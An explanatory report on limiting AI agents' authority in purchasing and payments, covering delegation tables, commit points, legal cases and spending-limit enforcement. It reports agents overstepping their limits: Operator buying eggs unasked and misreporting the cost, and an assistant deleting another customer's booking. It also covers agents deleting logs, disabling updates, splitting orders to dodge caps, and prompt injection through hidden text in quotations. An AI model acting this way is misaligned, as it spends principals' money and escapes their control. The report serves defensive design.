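# Scoped authority for procurement, triage and treasury agents: spending limits, dual approval and the line between suggesting and executing

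## What an agent's authority is, and the human rules it borrows

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that acts through other software as well as answering in text. It can send an email, fill in an order form or queue a bank transfer. Organisations now use agents to negotiate with suppliers, interview patients and plan payments, but a person commonly still signs the agreement, makes the clinical decision or releases the money. Such an agent has scoped authority, meaning it may take only named kinds of action, within stated limits, for a stated time. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Companies, governments and hospitals worked out long ago how to let one person act for another with limited authority, and designers of agents have adopted many of their rules.

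### One purchase order

Suppose a factory needs two new pumps at $9,200 each. The maintenance supervisor fills in a request, and the plant manager, whose budget covers the pumps, approves it. A buyer in the purchasing department collects three quotes and negotiates delivery, but the total of $18,400 is more than a buyer may sign for, so the purchasing manager signs the order. The supplier accepts. When the pumps arrive, the storekeeper counts them and records the receipt. A clerk in accounts compares the supplier's invoice with the order and the storekeeper's receipt, then prepares a payment. The finance manager checks it and releases the money.

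The seven people who have handled the order have very different powers. The supervisor may request the purchase, which binds nobody. The plant manager may approve it, which sets aside part of a budget but gives the supplier no claim. The purchasing manager's signature creates a debt once the supplier accepts, and the finance manager releases the payment, which the factory may struggle to get back. The buyer may sign smaller orders but not this one, and the clerk cannot release any payment. Yet the purchasing manager relies largely on the buyer's work when signing, and the finance manager relies largely on the clerk's when paying. An agent could take over the haggling or the invoice matching without changing who signs and who pays.

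### Capability, permission and authority

A draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), defines agents as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. In the design it describes, the agent receives an instruction, fetches further material that the instruction seems to require, passes all of it to the model, and may then act on the model's output. It can repeat this loop several times. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber-security agencies from five countries, adds that agents work towards objectives nobody has fully specified, and that some create further agents for parts of a job.

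An agent's capability is what it is able to do. Its permission is what its credentials let it do. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that other software checks before carrying out a request. The agent's authority is what its principal has authorised it to do. Suppose the factory's buyer hands the search for pumps to an agent. The agent has the capability to draft a contract amendment, and its account has permission to edit every contract in the company's files. But the buyer only asked for three quotes, and the computer system may have no record of that.

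An agent may be able to do something it has no authority to do. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that a customer had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. The booking system let the change through, but the assistant had no authority to make it. Arguably the user could not have given it that authority, because an agent's authority cannot be wider than its principal's, and one customer has no right to give away another's place.

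An agent's permissions can also exceed its authority because of who is asking. The six agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to do so. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its account may delete logs and no software checks whether the person asking may have them deleted. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a trusted program that a less trusted party induces to use its powers. Permissions can also exceed authority when a system checks an agent's entitlements only at start-up, because it will keep applying them after the principal has changed its mind.

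The opposite mismatch, authority without permission, looks harmless but has a side effect. People who want an agent to get on with a task lend it their own login. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, two of the institute's engineers report that this has quickly become a common pattern. It destroys the record of who did what, because the agent's actions appear under the employee's name. The engineers would give every agent its own identifier and its own credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. (Security documents, confusingly, use "principal" for any identity that a computer system recognises, so that an agent can be a principal in that sense while acting for one in the ordinary sense.)

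The standard remedy for excess permission is least privilege, which in this report's terms means cutting permission down to match authority. Under control AC-6 in NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, organisations should allow only the access that an assigned task needs. STIG Viewer's *Least Privilege* reproduces the wording, which covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users", so the rule applied to software before anyone built agents on language models.

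Least privilege is harder to establish for an agent than for a payroll program, which does the same things every month, so an administrator can list them. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish it when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also ask how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, and how to handle delegation when it acts on someone else's behalf. They left these questions open for public comment. Their paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

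### Four arrangements made for people

The delegation-of-authority table, a list of who may commit the organisation to what, is probably the oldest of the borrowed devices. Organisations use it because a board or an owner cannot decide everything, and because staff need to know whose approval counts. Here is an invented example for the pump factory:

| Job title | Agree to a purchase | Sign a purchase order | Release a payment |
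|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance supervisor | up to $1,000 | no | no |
| Plant manager | up to $25,000 | no | no |
| Buyer | no | up to $10,000 | no |
| Purchasing manager | no | up to $100,000 | no |
| Finance manager | no | no | up to $50,000 |
| Chief financial officer | up to $250,000 | no | up to $250,000 |

Governments similarly issue warrants that state how much a contracting officer may sign for. Real tables usually have more columns, and many of the rules for using them are unwritten. For example, a plant manager is expected to ask before buying from a relative's firm, and nobody is supposed to split a $30,000 job into two $15,000 orders. Employees know these rules, but software cannot apply them until someone writes them down. Procurify's *Agentic Procurement*, a guide from a seller of purchasing software, therefore makes codified approval authority a condition of delegating to an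 agent, with limits by department, location, category and amount.

The limits in the table still allow one person to both agree to a purchase and pay for it. The plant manager cannot agree to a purchase of $80,000 and the finance manager cannot pay for it, so both steps go up to the chief financial officer.

Separation of duties guards against people misusing access they legitimately hold. NIST's control AC-5, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties*, addresses the abuse of "authorized privileges" and aims to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". If a fraud needs two people, a dishonest employee has to find a partner and risk being reported. According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5*, the control requires organizations to document which duties need different people and then set system access to match.

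Auditors also care about segregation of duties, because a thief usually profits only if the theft stays hidden. AGA, the Association of Government Accountants, warns that a user with too much access to systems or information may be able to commit fraud and conceal it. NIST therefore says that staff who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. The US Government Accountability Office revised its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) partly to help managers deal with fraud and improper payments, and the standards list segregation of duties among the control activities that managers design.

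According to the longer discussion in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, violations of AC-5 can span several systems, so an organisation has to look at all of its systems together. An employee might be able to add a supplier in the purchasing software and release payments in the bank's portal, a conflict that neither program would show on its own. This is especially relevant to agents because companies often install them to connect such systems, and an administrator who grants an agent access one system at a time may never see the combination.

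The maker-checker arrangement, familiar from banking, applies the separation to each transaction. The maker prepares it, and a different party, the checker, verifies and releases it. UpGuard's *AC-5*, a security vendor's commentary on the NIST control, describes the aim as preventing one person from both initiating and approving a sensitive transaction. In the pump purchase, the clerk is the maker and the finance manager is the checker. Their arrangement guards against honest mistakes as well as fraud, since a second person may notice two transposed digits in an account number, but it offers little protection if the checker releases transactions without examining them.

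Medicine requires a second signature to guard against inexperience rather than theft. A medical student may examine a patient, work out a plan and write an order for a drug, but a qualified clinician must co-sign the order. Trainees have to practise on real patients to learn, and those patients need protection from beginners' mistakes. Two features of this model recur in designs for agents, including those in which a physician oversees an AI system that takes patient histories. Supervision loosens as the trainee improves, and the timing of the signature varies. A student's order typically waits until the supervisor has signed, whereas a more senior trainee's order often takes effect at once and the supervisor reviews it afterwards, so the patient may already have had the drug by the time anyone finds an error.

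Each of the four arrangements addresses a different risk, so a company that copies one for its agents still lacks the others. For example, an agent with a $10,000 limit may still be making and checking its own payments, and an agent that needs a co-signature for every order may still hold credentials that would let it order without one.

### When the delegate is software

The six agencies warn that governance mechanisms designed for people "do not always translate effectively" to autonomous agents. The agencies do not assess each human rule, but the ones likely to work poorly for agents are fairly easy to identify.

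Speed is the first issue, because limits on amounts are set with a human pace in mind. A buyer who may sign orders of up to $10,000, and who signs six a day, can commit at most $60,000 before a manager reads the day's list. An agent with the same limit that places one order a minute can commit $4.8 million in eight hours without breaking the rule. NIST's engineers expect the speed and scale of agents to far exceed those of people, and the six agencies add that agents' processes can run faster than humans can monitor them.

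A related difficulty is that a company can run many copies of an agent, and an agent may start others. Separation of duties works on people because two employees have separate interests and judgement, so collusion takes effort. Two copies of one model can have separate logins and still misread an invoice in the same way without colluding. The six agencies recommend separating duties among agents, with roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" and delegations that expire. This limits what a single compromised agent can reach, but whether it provides independent judgement depends on what the agents have in common. Separating duties can also blur responsibility. The agencies note that when planning, retrieval and execution agents together approve a wrong payment, it becomes difficult to tell which component or design choice caused the error.

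A buyer who takes bribes can lose a job and go to prison, and a clinician can lose a licence. Much of the restraint in the human arrangements comes from these prospects and isn't written in the table of limits. An agent has no career or licence to lose, so some person or organisation has to bear the consequences of its errors, and the agencies tell deployers to settle in advance who that is. An agent also lacks the ordinary caution that would probably lead a technician to ask why before tidying away the firewall logs. The agencies also give the example of an agent that is told to keep a server running as much as possible and disables security updates because they require a restart.

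Some of the differences favour software. An organisation can check an agent's authorisation at every request, issue credentials that expire when a task ends, and revoke them mid-task. No employee would accept such controls, and few companies could apply them to people. The agencies recommend all of these measures but caution that an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical, so a good record over the past month is weaker evidence about next month than it would be for a payroll program.

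The last difference has no close human counterpart. A language model receives its principal's instructions and the documents it reads as text in the same input, and it does not reliably distinguish between them. Someone who controls a document can therefore plant instructions in it, which is called prompt injection. For example, a supplier could add a line to a quotation, in white type on a white page, telling the buyer's agent to accept the price. A human buyer who found that line would think it odd and call the supplier. According to the agencies, harmful instructions can arrive through emails, web searches and text that the agent's own tools return to the model.

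Their worked example is a hypothetical procurement agent. To reduce friction, an organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews that access only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. The example shows why written instructions are a poor way to enforce a limit. An attacker who can alter what the agent reads may get round any rule that exists only as text given to the model, but can't use a permission the agent never had without finding another set of credentials.

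Official rules for agents are still being written. NIST is preparing versions of its 800-53 controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but its project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (October 2026) still lists both as proposed use cases. (The title follows an executive order that has US agencies write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence".) For now, the six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that would keep agents away from supplier contracts, patients and payments. But the same guidance sets out rules requiring a person to approve high-stakes actions before an agent carries them out, so the agencies evidently expect organisations to go further than the advice.

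## Where a suggestion becomes an action

A rule that a person must approve high-stakes actions works only if everyone agrees on when the action happens. It happens at the commit point, the step that binds a principal, moves money or changes a patient's care, and that can't be undone without someone else's consent or some loss. Until then, an agent's output is a suggestion, however polished, and the principal can drop it and lose only some time.

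The commit points in the purchase of the two pumps are the supplier's acceptance of the signed order and the release of the payment. The plant manager's approval is not one of them. A buyer can usually withdraw an order until the supplier accepts it. But a supplier's software may accept it within seconds, so a cautious company treats sending the order as the commit point.

### A ladder of authority

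An agent's authority can stop at various distances from the commit point. Here is a ladder of seven rungs, applied to the pumps:

| Rung | What the agent may do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Look through past orders, contracts and quotations | It misses a contract that already fixes the price, or passes confidential terms to an outside search service |
| Draft | Write a request for quotations that a buyer may send | It gives the wrong flow rate, and the buyer sends the letter unread |
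| Recommend | Name the best of three suppliers, with reasons | It leaves out a fourth supplier that was cheaper |
| Negotiate | Exchange messages with suppliers about price and delivery | It reveals the most the factory will pay, or makes a promise that a supplier acts on |
| Prepare for release | Fill in an order or payment so that one click sends it | It enters a fraudster's account number beside the right amount |
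| Execute within limits | Place orders of up to $10,000 | It places ten permitted orders for pumps nobody needs |
| Execute freely | Place and pay for any order | It spends whatever the account can reach before anyone notices |

In principle, the commit point falls between preparing for release and executing within limits. On the five lower rungs, a person still takes the step that binds the factory or moves its money, but how much that person contributes varies. A buyer who receives three quotations has to think about them, whereas a finance manager who receives a finished payment only has to click, and a wrong account number would not stand out.

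Negotiating is the awkward case, because an agent that writes to suppliers may cross the commit point without using any purchasing software. It can also do harm without crossing that point. If it tells a supplier the highest price the factory will pay, it has bound nobody and spent nothing, but the disclosure can't be undone. So a company also needs limits on what the agent can read and whom it can write to.

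*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and the tasks with the agent. At level 3, the agent leads and consults the user about preferences. At level 4, the agent turns to the user only when something blocks it, such as a consequential action that needs sign-off. At level 5, the user can only watch the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels and traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely.

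The two ways of grading can give different results. An agent that searches old contracts all night without consulting anyone is at level 5 but on the bottom rung. An agent that has the tools to move money but asks about each invoice it pays is at level 4 at most. Feng and colleagues account for this by separating autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on an agent's tools. Their example is an agent that runs continuously without supervision but can only use a calculator. They also point out that a level 4 agent carries similar risks to a level 5 agent if it needs only a simple approval to do what the level 5 agent does alone. The same applies to an agent whose payments need only one click to release.

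Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent could reliably identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval. A principal can avoid part of that problem by listing the commit points in advance and placing a control at each, so the agent does not have to recognise them.

### The Operator purchase

In February 2025 an AI agent bought eggs when it had authority only to look for them. A Washington Post journalist was testing Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser by moving a cursor and typing. In the journalist's account, which NZ Herald republished, the request was to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator needed logins for grocery delivery sites, and the journalist supplied them without thinking about the credit cards saved in those accounts. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, and the journalist said it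 could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to Instacart instead, and the journalist walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, the journalist got an alert from the credit card app about a purchase.

OpenAI designed its Operator agent to ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase, but the agent bought eggs without asking. The eggs cost $13.19, and delivery, service and priority fees, a tip and a bag charge brought the total to $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Operator*. The agent reported $19.68. OpenAI told a journalist that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

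The unguarded commit point was the button that placed the order at Instacart's checkout. The journalist had given Operator authority to recommend, or at most to fill a basket, but the login and saved card gave it permission to execute. The only safeguards before the order were the wording of the request and Operator's practice of asking first, and both relied on the model. The card company's alert came after the order. An account with no saved card would probably have prevented the purchase, because Operator would have had to ask for a card number. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes another safeguard, in which the agent hands control back to the user when it gets stuck. This didn't help here, because an agent can make an unwanted purchase without getting stuck.

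### Hard cases

Pressing a checkout button clearly places an order, but in other arrangements the commit point is harder to see. A useful test is whether the agent's output would take effect if nobody did anything more. If it would, it is an action rather than a suggestion.

Suppose an agent may only draft letters and save them in a folder, but an old rule in the mail system sends everything in that folder at five o'clock. If nobody checks the folder before then, the agent is in effect sending every letter it saves. Purchasing software may have similar rules, such as one that turns any request under $500 into an order. To find out whether an agent can only suggest or can also execute, an administrator has to follow its output through every system that picks it up.

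A recommendation that takes effect unless someone objects within an hour is also an action, with its commit point at the end of the hour. The delay is useful because a manager who happens to look can stop an error before it takes effect. But the record cannot show that anybody approved, because a manager who read the recommendation and agreed leaves the same record as one who never saw it. Such an agent belongs on the rung of executing within limits. To move it down a rung, the company would have to reverse the default, so that the recommendation lapses if nobody answers.

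An agent that books a $400 hotel room with a $50 cancellation fee has passed a commit point, even though the booking is reversible, because undoing it costs money. The commitment is $50 until the cancellation deadline and $400 afterwards. One such booking hardly matters, but an agent that made and cancelled a hundred would cost its principal $5,000, so reversibility alone doesn't justify leaving these bookings unguarded. If cancellation is free until Friday, the commit point moves to Friday, and the booking resembles the recommendation with the one-hour delay, because it becomes binding if nobody acts.

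The terms of a booking can matter as much as its price. According to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026), a consumer who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget but not every choice the agent makes. The article describes an open standard that records the terms an agent agreed to before a purchase and halts higher-risk choices until a person approves them. A signed mandate similarly records what the user authorised.

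Suppose an agent ranks forty bids and the buyer reads only the top twenty. The ranking is a suggestion for those twenty, since the buyer may prefer the ninth bid to the first, but for the rest it amounts to a rejection that no person has considered. The factory could still read the other twenty, so it has not committed itself, but those bidders have in practice already lost. The buyer could at least open a few low-ranked bids at random to see how often the agent ranks a good one too low.

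An email reading "we accept" is the hardest case, because its effect depends on the law and on what the parties have already said. If the supplier has made a firm offer of two pumps for $18,400, the email may complete a contract, even though the factory considers the agent only a negotiator and nobody has signed an order. If both sides agreed beforehand that only a signed purchase order binds them, the email probably commits neither. Software that scans outgoing emails for the word "accept" would miss "go ahead and ship them". It is safer to tell suppliers in writing, before negotiations start, that the agent cannot conclude a contract.

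### When an agent's words bind its principal

In law, a human agent has actual authority to do what the principal has expressly or implicitly asked for. The agent has apparent authority when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. The factory's buyer has actual authority to sign orders of up to $10,000. But if the factory has paid without complaint for several $18,000 orders that this buyer signed, the supplier may reasonably assume that the buyer can sign another, and the factory will probably have to honour it. The factory cannot rely on its internal table of limits, because the supplier never saw it. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised deal afterwards, for instance by installing the pumps.

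Strictly, these doctrines concern people and companies, since software has no legal personality, but courts may extend them to AI agents. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* introduces a discussion with Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and David Hoffman, a law professor. The discussion covers how agency law, including ratification, could bind companies to contracts that their AI agents negotiate. If courts take that approach, an agent with a name, a corporate email address and freedom to negotiate may appear to have authority that it lacks under the company's internal rules.

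The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, addresses the narrower question of whether a contract can exist when no person looked at it. Under section 14, enacted in Minnesota Statutes as *Automated Transactions*, the electronic agents of two parties may form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a person may also form one, for example when a shopper presses a button knowing that it will complete the sale. Ordinary contract law determines the terms. The factory therefore could not escape the pump contract merely by showing that nobody had read the email. However, section 14 only allows such a contract to arise, and does not settle what happens when an agent goes beyond what its user authorised.

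The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, which countries may choose to enact. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide. Under Article 5, nobody can challenge a contract solely because no person reviewed what the system did. Article 7 attributes a system's actions according to the procedure the parties have agreed or, if there is none, to the person who uses the system to perform those actions. An unexpected outcome does not by itself defeat attribution. Factors that help identify the user include who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. According to the guide, Article 7 leaves liability to other rules and does not displace the law of agency, so the arguments about actual and apparent authority remain available.

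Article 8, which is optional, prevents the other party from relying on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. If the factory's agent orders 200 pumps instead of two, a supplier who knows the factory would have trouble insisting on the sale. If the agent agrees to pay 15 per cent too much, the supplier has little reason to suspect a mistake and can probably hold the factory to the price. A supplier who hid an instruction in its quotation would certainly know that the factory did not expect the agent to obey it. The factory would still have to show that it could not reasonably have expected this, which arguably gets harder as warnings about prompt injection spread.

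Businesses can settle some of this in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for doing so, though the European Law Institute had not adopted them as of the May 2026 draft.

An agent can also cost its principal money without making a contract. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to another page of the site, where the airline stated that it did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the reduced fare, but the airline refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution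 Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. He found that Air Canada had failed in its duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The airline denied liability for information from the chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The ruling did not depend on whether the chatbot could change a fare or pay a refund, so even an agent on the lowest rungs of the ladder can create a liability if it talks to customers.

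PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (July 2026) still treats Moffatt as the leading case. It overstates the decision by saying that Moffatt established that companies are liable for statements their AI systems make. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada had failed to produce the contract terms it relied on. Liability also depended on a lack of reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot properly might not be liable. The article's other main example did not lead to a ruling. In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, invented a limit of one device per subscription, and a co-founder publicly disowned the rule.

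A higher court has since considered who is acting when an agent visits a website. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon at a user's request. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the store, and it sued under laws against unauthorised computer access. A federal district court granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, which Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction* took to mean that a merchant's prohibition overrides a user's permission. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the judges concluded that on the record before them the user was accessing Amazon's computers with the agent's assistance, and Perplexity was not. The user's own browser communicated with Amazon, and Perplexity's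 servers had no direct contact with it. An agent that runs on its provider's servers might therefore be treated differently.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling is about access to computers and does not settle whether an agent's click makes a binding contract for its user, a question Mondaq had listed as open in March. Still, the appeals court, the tribunal in Moffatt and UNCITRAL's drafters all focused on the person or company using the software rather than on the software itself. Someone in the egg buyer's position should probably expect to pay, since the shop has dealt with a logged-in customer and has no obvious reason to suspect a mistake.

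### When a score counts as a decision

Contract law determines whether an agent's output binds its principal. Data-protection law protects the person affected by the output, such as a loan applicant or a patient, and may draw the line between suggestion and action earlier. UNCITRAL's drafters deliberately kept the word "decision" out of Article 5 to avoid implying that an automated system has a will of its own. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had called a computed score a decision seven months before the Commission adopted their text.

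SCHUFA is a German company that computes scores predicting whether people will repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms, withheld the details as trade secrets and added that its clients made the actual contractual decisions. The case, CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), turned on Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court reasoned as follows:

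1. Article 22(1) applies if there is a decision, if that decision rests solely on automated processing, and if it has legal effects on a person or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
2. "Decision" is a broad term and can cover the calculation of a credit score.
3. SCHUFA produces the score by automated processing.
4. Lenders draw strongly on the score. The German court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases".
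5. The score therefore affects the applicant significantly, at the very least.
6. So where a score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit, producing it is itself a decision under Article 22(1).

The Court also noted that if the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. The bank could not supply one either, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. On the Court's reading, such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

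A lender may dispute the fourth premise by replying that a person really reviews each application. If loan officers look at income and savings, and regularly lend to people with poor scores, then a poor score no longer leads to refusal in almost all cases. The score no longer plays a determining role, and the conclusion does not follow. The third premise still holds, since SCHUFA computes the score automatically. The commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) supports this reading, because it traces the Court's conclusion to a factual finding about how lenders use the scores. The same score could presumably count as a decision at one bank and only as information at another.

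The reply needs more than a human signature, however. The Court relied on how closely the outcomes followed the score, not on whether a bank employee had signed the refusals. It set no percentage, and the rate of agreement alone would not show whether officers exercised judgment. Officers who study every file and usually find the score sound will produce much the same figures as officers who accept whatever the screen shows, as reviewers often do. A lender that wanted to rely on its officers would probably have to show what information they see, that they have the time and power to depart from the score, and that they sometimes do.

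The reply also doesn't apply to the bids that the buyer never opened, since nobody reviewed them. Most of those bidders could not invoke Article 22, because it protects people, not companies. A job applicant in the unread half of a ranking would have a better case, because the regulation lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision.

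## Spending limits: what they contain, how they are enforced and how high to set them

Once a company has identified its commit points, it can let an agent pass some of them on its own, within a spending limit. The limit includes more than an amount.

### The parts of a limit

Suppose the factory lets an agent reorder spare parts for its pumps. A usable limit has at least six parts:

| Part | Setting for the spare-parts agent | What can happen without it |
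|---|---|---|
| Amount per transaction | $5,000, including tax and delivery | One mistaken order uses up the whole budget |
| Running total | $20,000 in any seven days | Many permitted orders add up to a large sum |
| Payee list | Six suppliers, each with a bank account number | Money goes to a stranger |
| Category | Seals, bearings and impellers | The agent buys anything else that those suppliers sell |
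| Expiry | 31 December | The agent keeps its authority after everyone has forgotten about it |
| Number of uses | Ten orders in any seven days | An agent stuck in a loop places hundreds of small orders |

A cap on each transaction restricts very little on its own. An agent with a $5,000 cap that makes 40 purchases a day can spend $200,000 a day. Splitting an order also defeats the cap. An agent that isn't allowed to order the two pumps for $18,400 could ask the supplier to bill them as four instalments of $4,600. It might do so simply because its task is to get the pumps and the software has rejected the larger amount.

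The running total cuts the most the agent can spend from $200,000 a day to $20,000 a week, but the four instalments would still fit within it. To catch them, the software must add up recent orders for the same item from the same supplier and compare the sum with the $5,000 cap. If the running total resets every Monday, the agent can spend $20,000 on Sunday evening and another $20,000 on Monday morning. A limit on any seven consecutive days prevents this.

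Separate budgets for each supplier leave a similar gap. If six suppliers each have a budget of $5,000 a week, the agent can spend $30,000 a week, and adding a seventh raises that to $35,000 although nobody has approved a higher total. Dakota, a payments platform, therefore lets customers add a payee only if the resulting rule caps the total amount or number of payments. Replacing one payee with another counts as an addition, because the new payee starts with an unspent budget.

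The payee and category checks are only as reliable as the information they use. If the agent labels its own purchases, it can label a laptop as a bearing, so the category should come from the supplier's catalogue or another source the agent can't edit. The software should compare bank account numbers as well as names, since a fraudster can easily copy a supplier's name onto an invoice.

### Checking a request

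The software that enforces the limit could run this procedure for each request, with "spent" and "uses" covering the last seven days:

```
authorise(request):
    lock the record for this limit
    if today is after the expiry date:        refuse
    if the account is not on the payee list:  refuse
    if the category is not allowed:           refuse
    if amount > cap per transaction:          hold for a person
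    if uses + 1 > maximum uses:               refuse
    if spent + reserved + amount > budget:    refuse
    reserved = reserved + amount
    uses = uses + 1
    unlock the record      (refusing or holding also unlocks it)

    result = pay(request)

    if result is "paid":     move amount from reserved to spent
    if result is "failed":   subtract amount from reserved; uses = uses - 1
    if result is "unknown":  leave amount reserved and alert a person
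```

The procedure reserves the money before it pays, because a company may run several copies of an agent at once. Suppose $6,000 of the weekly budget remains and two copies each try to place a $5,000 order. If the software only compared each order with what the factory had already spent, both copies could pass the check before either payment went through, and the factory would spend $10,000. With a reservation, the first request sets aside $5,000, leaving only $1,000 for the second. The lock makes the second request wait the few milliseconds this takes.

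A payment with an unknown result, such as one where the bank's reply never arrives, should keep its reservation. If the software released it, the agent might try again and pay twice. A unique reference on each request also lets the bank recognise and discard repeats.

In this procedure the cap is also the approval threshold, so any action above it waits for a person to approve it. If that person approves an order, the software should still reserve the money before paying. Otherwise the approved order and the agent's smaller ones could together exceed the budget.

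### Enforcing a limit outside the model

If a spending limit exists only in the model's instructions, such as "never spend more than $5,000", nothing blocks the payment when the model does not comply. The model may misread an invoice, lose track of what it spent earlier in the week, or follow an injected instruction. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests in which the model tended to go beyond the scope of its authorised tasks without checking back (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). An agent should still be told its limit, so that it does not waste time negotiating an order it can't place.

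A policy engine is software outside the model that checks each requested action against fixed rules and allows, blocks or holds it. The procedure above would run there. The engine checks only the requests that pass through it, so if the spare-parts agent also has a web browser and a saved company card, the agent can bypass the purchasing software and buy from a supplier's website. A general-purpose tool such as a browser can reach many more commit points than an administrator would list for it.

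Limits on the payment credential close much of that gap. A company can give the agent a card number that works for one supplier, up to $5,000, until Friday. The card issuer will decline any other purchase, whichever website the agent uses. A card with a $10 limit would have stopped Operator's egg purchase. But a card issuer usually sees the shop and the amount but not the items, so it can't tell bearings from laptops. A company that also wants to control which items the agent buys still needs the policy engine.

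Where a digital signature releases the money, whoever controls the signing key controls the payment. Fireblocks, which safeguards digital currency for businesses, describes an agent that pays for online services without ever holding the signing key. The agent asks Fireblocks to sign each payment, and Fireblocks first applies the customer's rules. These can cap each payment, limit the hourly or daily total, restrict payments to listed recipients, and require a person to approve payments above a set amount on a phone. The agent's code contains no spending cap. The agent can check that its account holds enough money, but a funded account "pays whatever the merchant quotes unless a Policy rule says otherwise".

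Because the rules are outside the agent, they still apply if an attacker takes over the computer it runs on. The attacker can request payments but can't sign them. Fireblocks also advises customers to give each agent a separate account with little money in it. If an account holds $500, an attacker who finds a mistake in the rules can take no more than $500. The attacker may also be able to take each automatic refill, so Fireblocks recommends combining scheduled refills with the hourly or daily ceiling. These precautions matter more here than with a card, because nobody can reverse the transfers.

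An attacker who can't get around the rules may try to change them. The agent's credentials should therefore not allow it to edit its own limit, and Fireblocks recommends requiring two approvers for any policy change. Without a second approver, an employee could raise the limit, let the agent pay a friend's company and lower the limit again before anyone looked.

### Mandates that others can check

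A policy engine protects the company that runs it, but outside shops and banks can't see its rules. A shop that receives an agent's order therefore can't tell whether anybody authorised it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay.

Google proposed AP2 in September 2025 with PayPal and other companies. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* later announced version 0.2 and the protocol's transfer to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. The FIDO Alliance (2026) confirmed the contribution on 28 April and assigned its review and development to a working group whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa. Version 0.2 is therefore a starting point for a standard, and its details may change.

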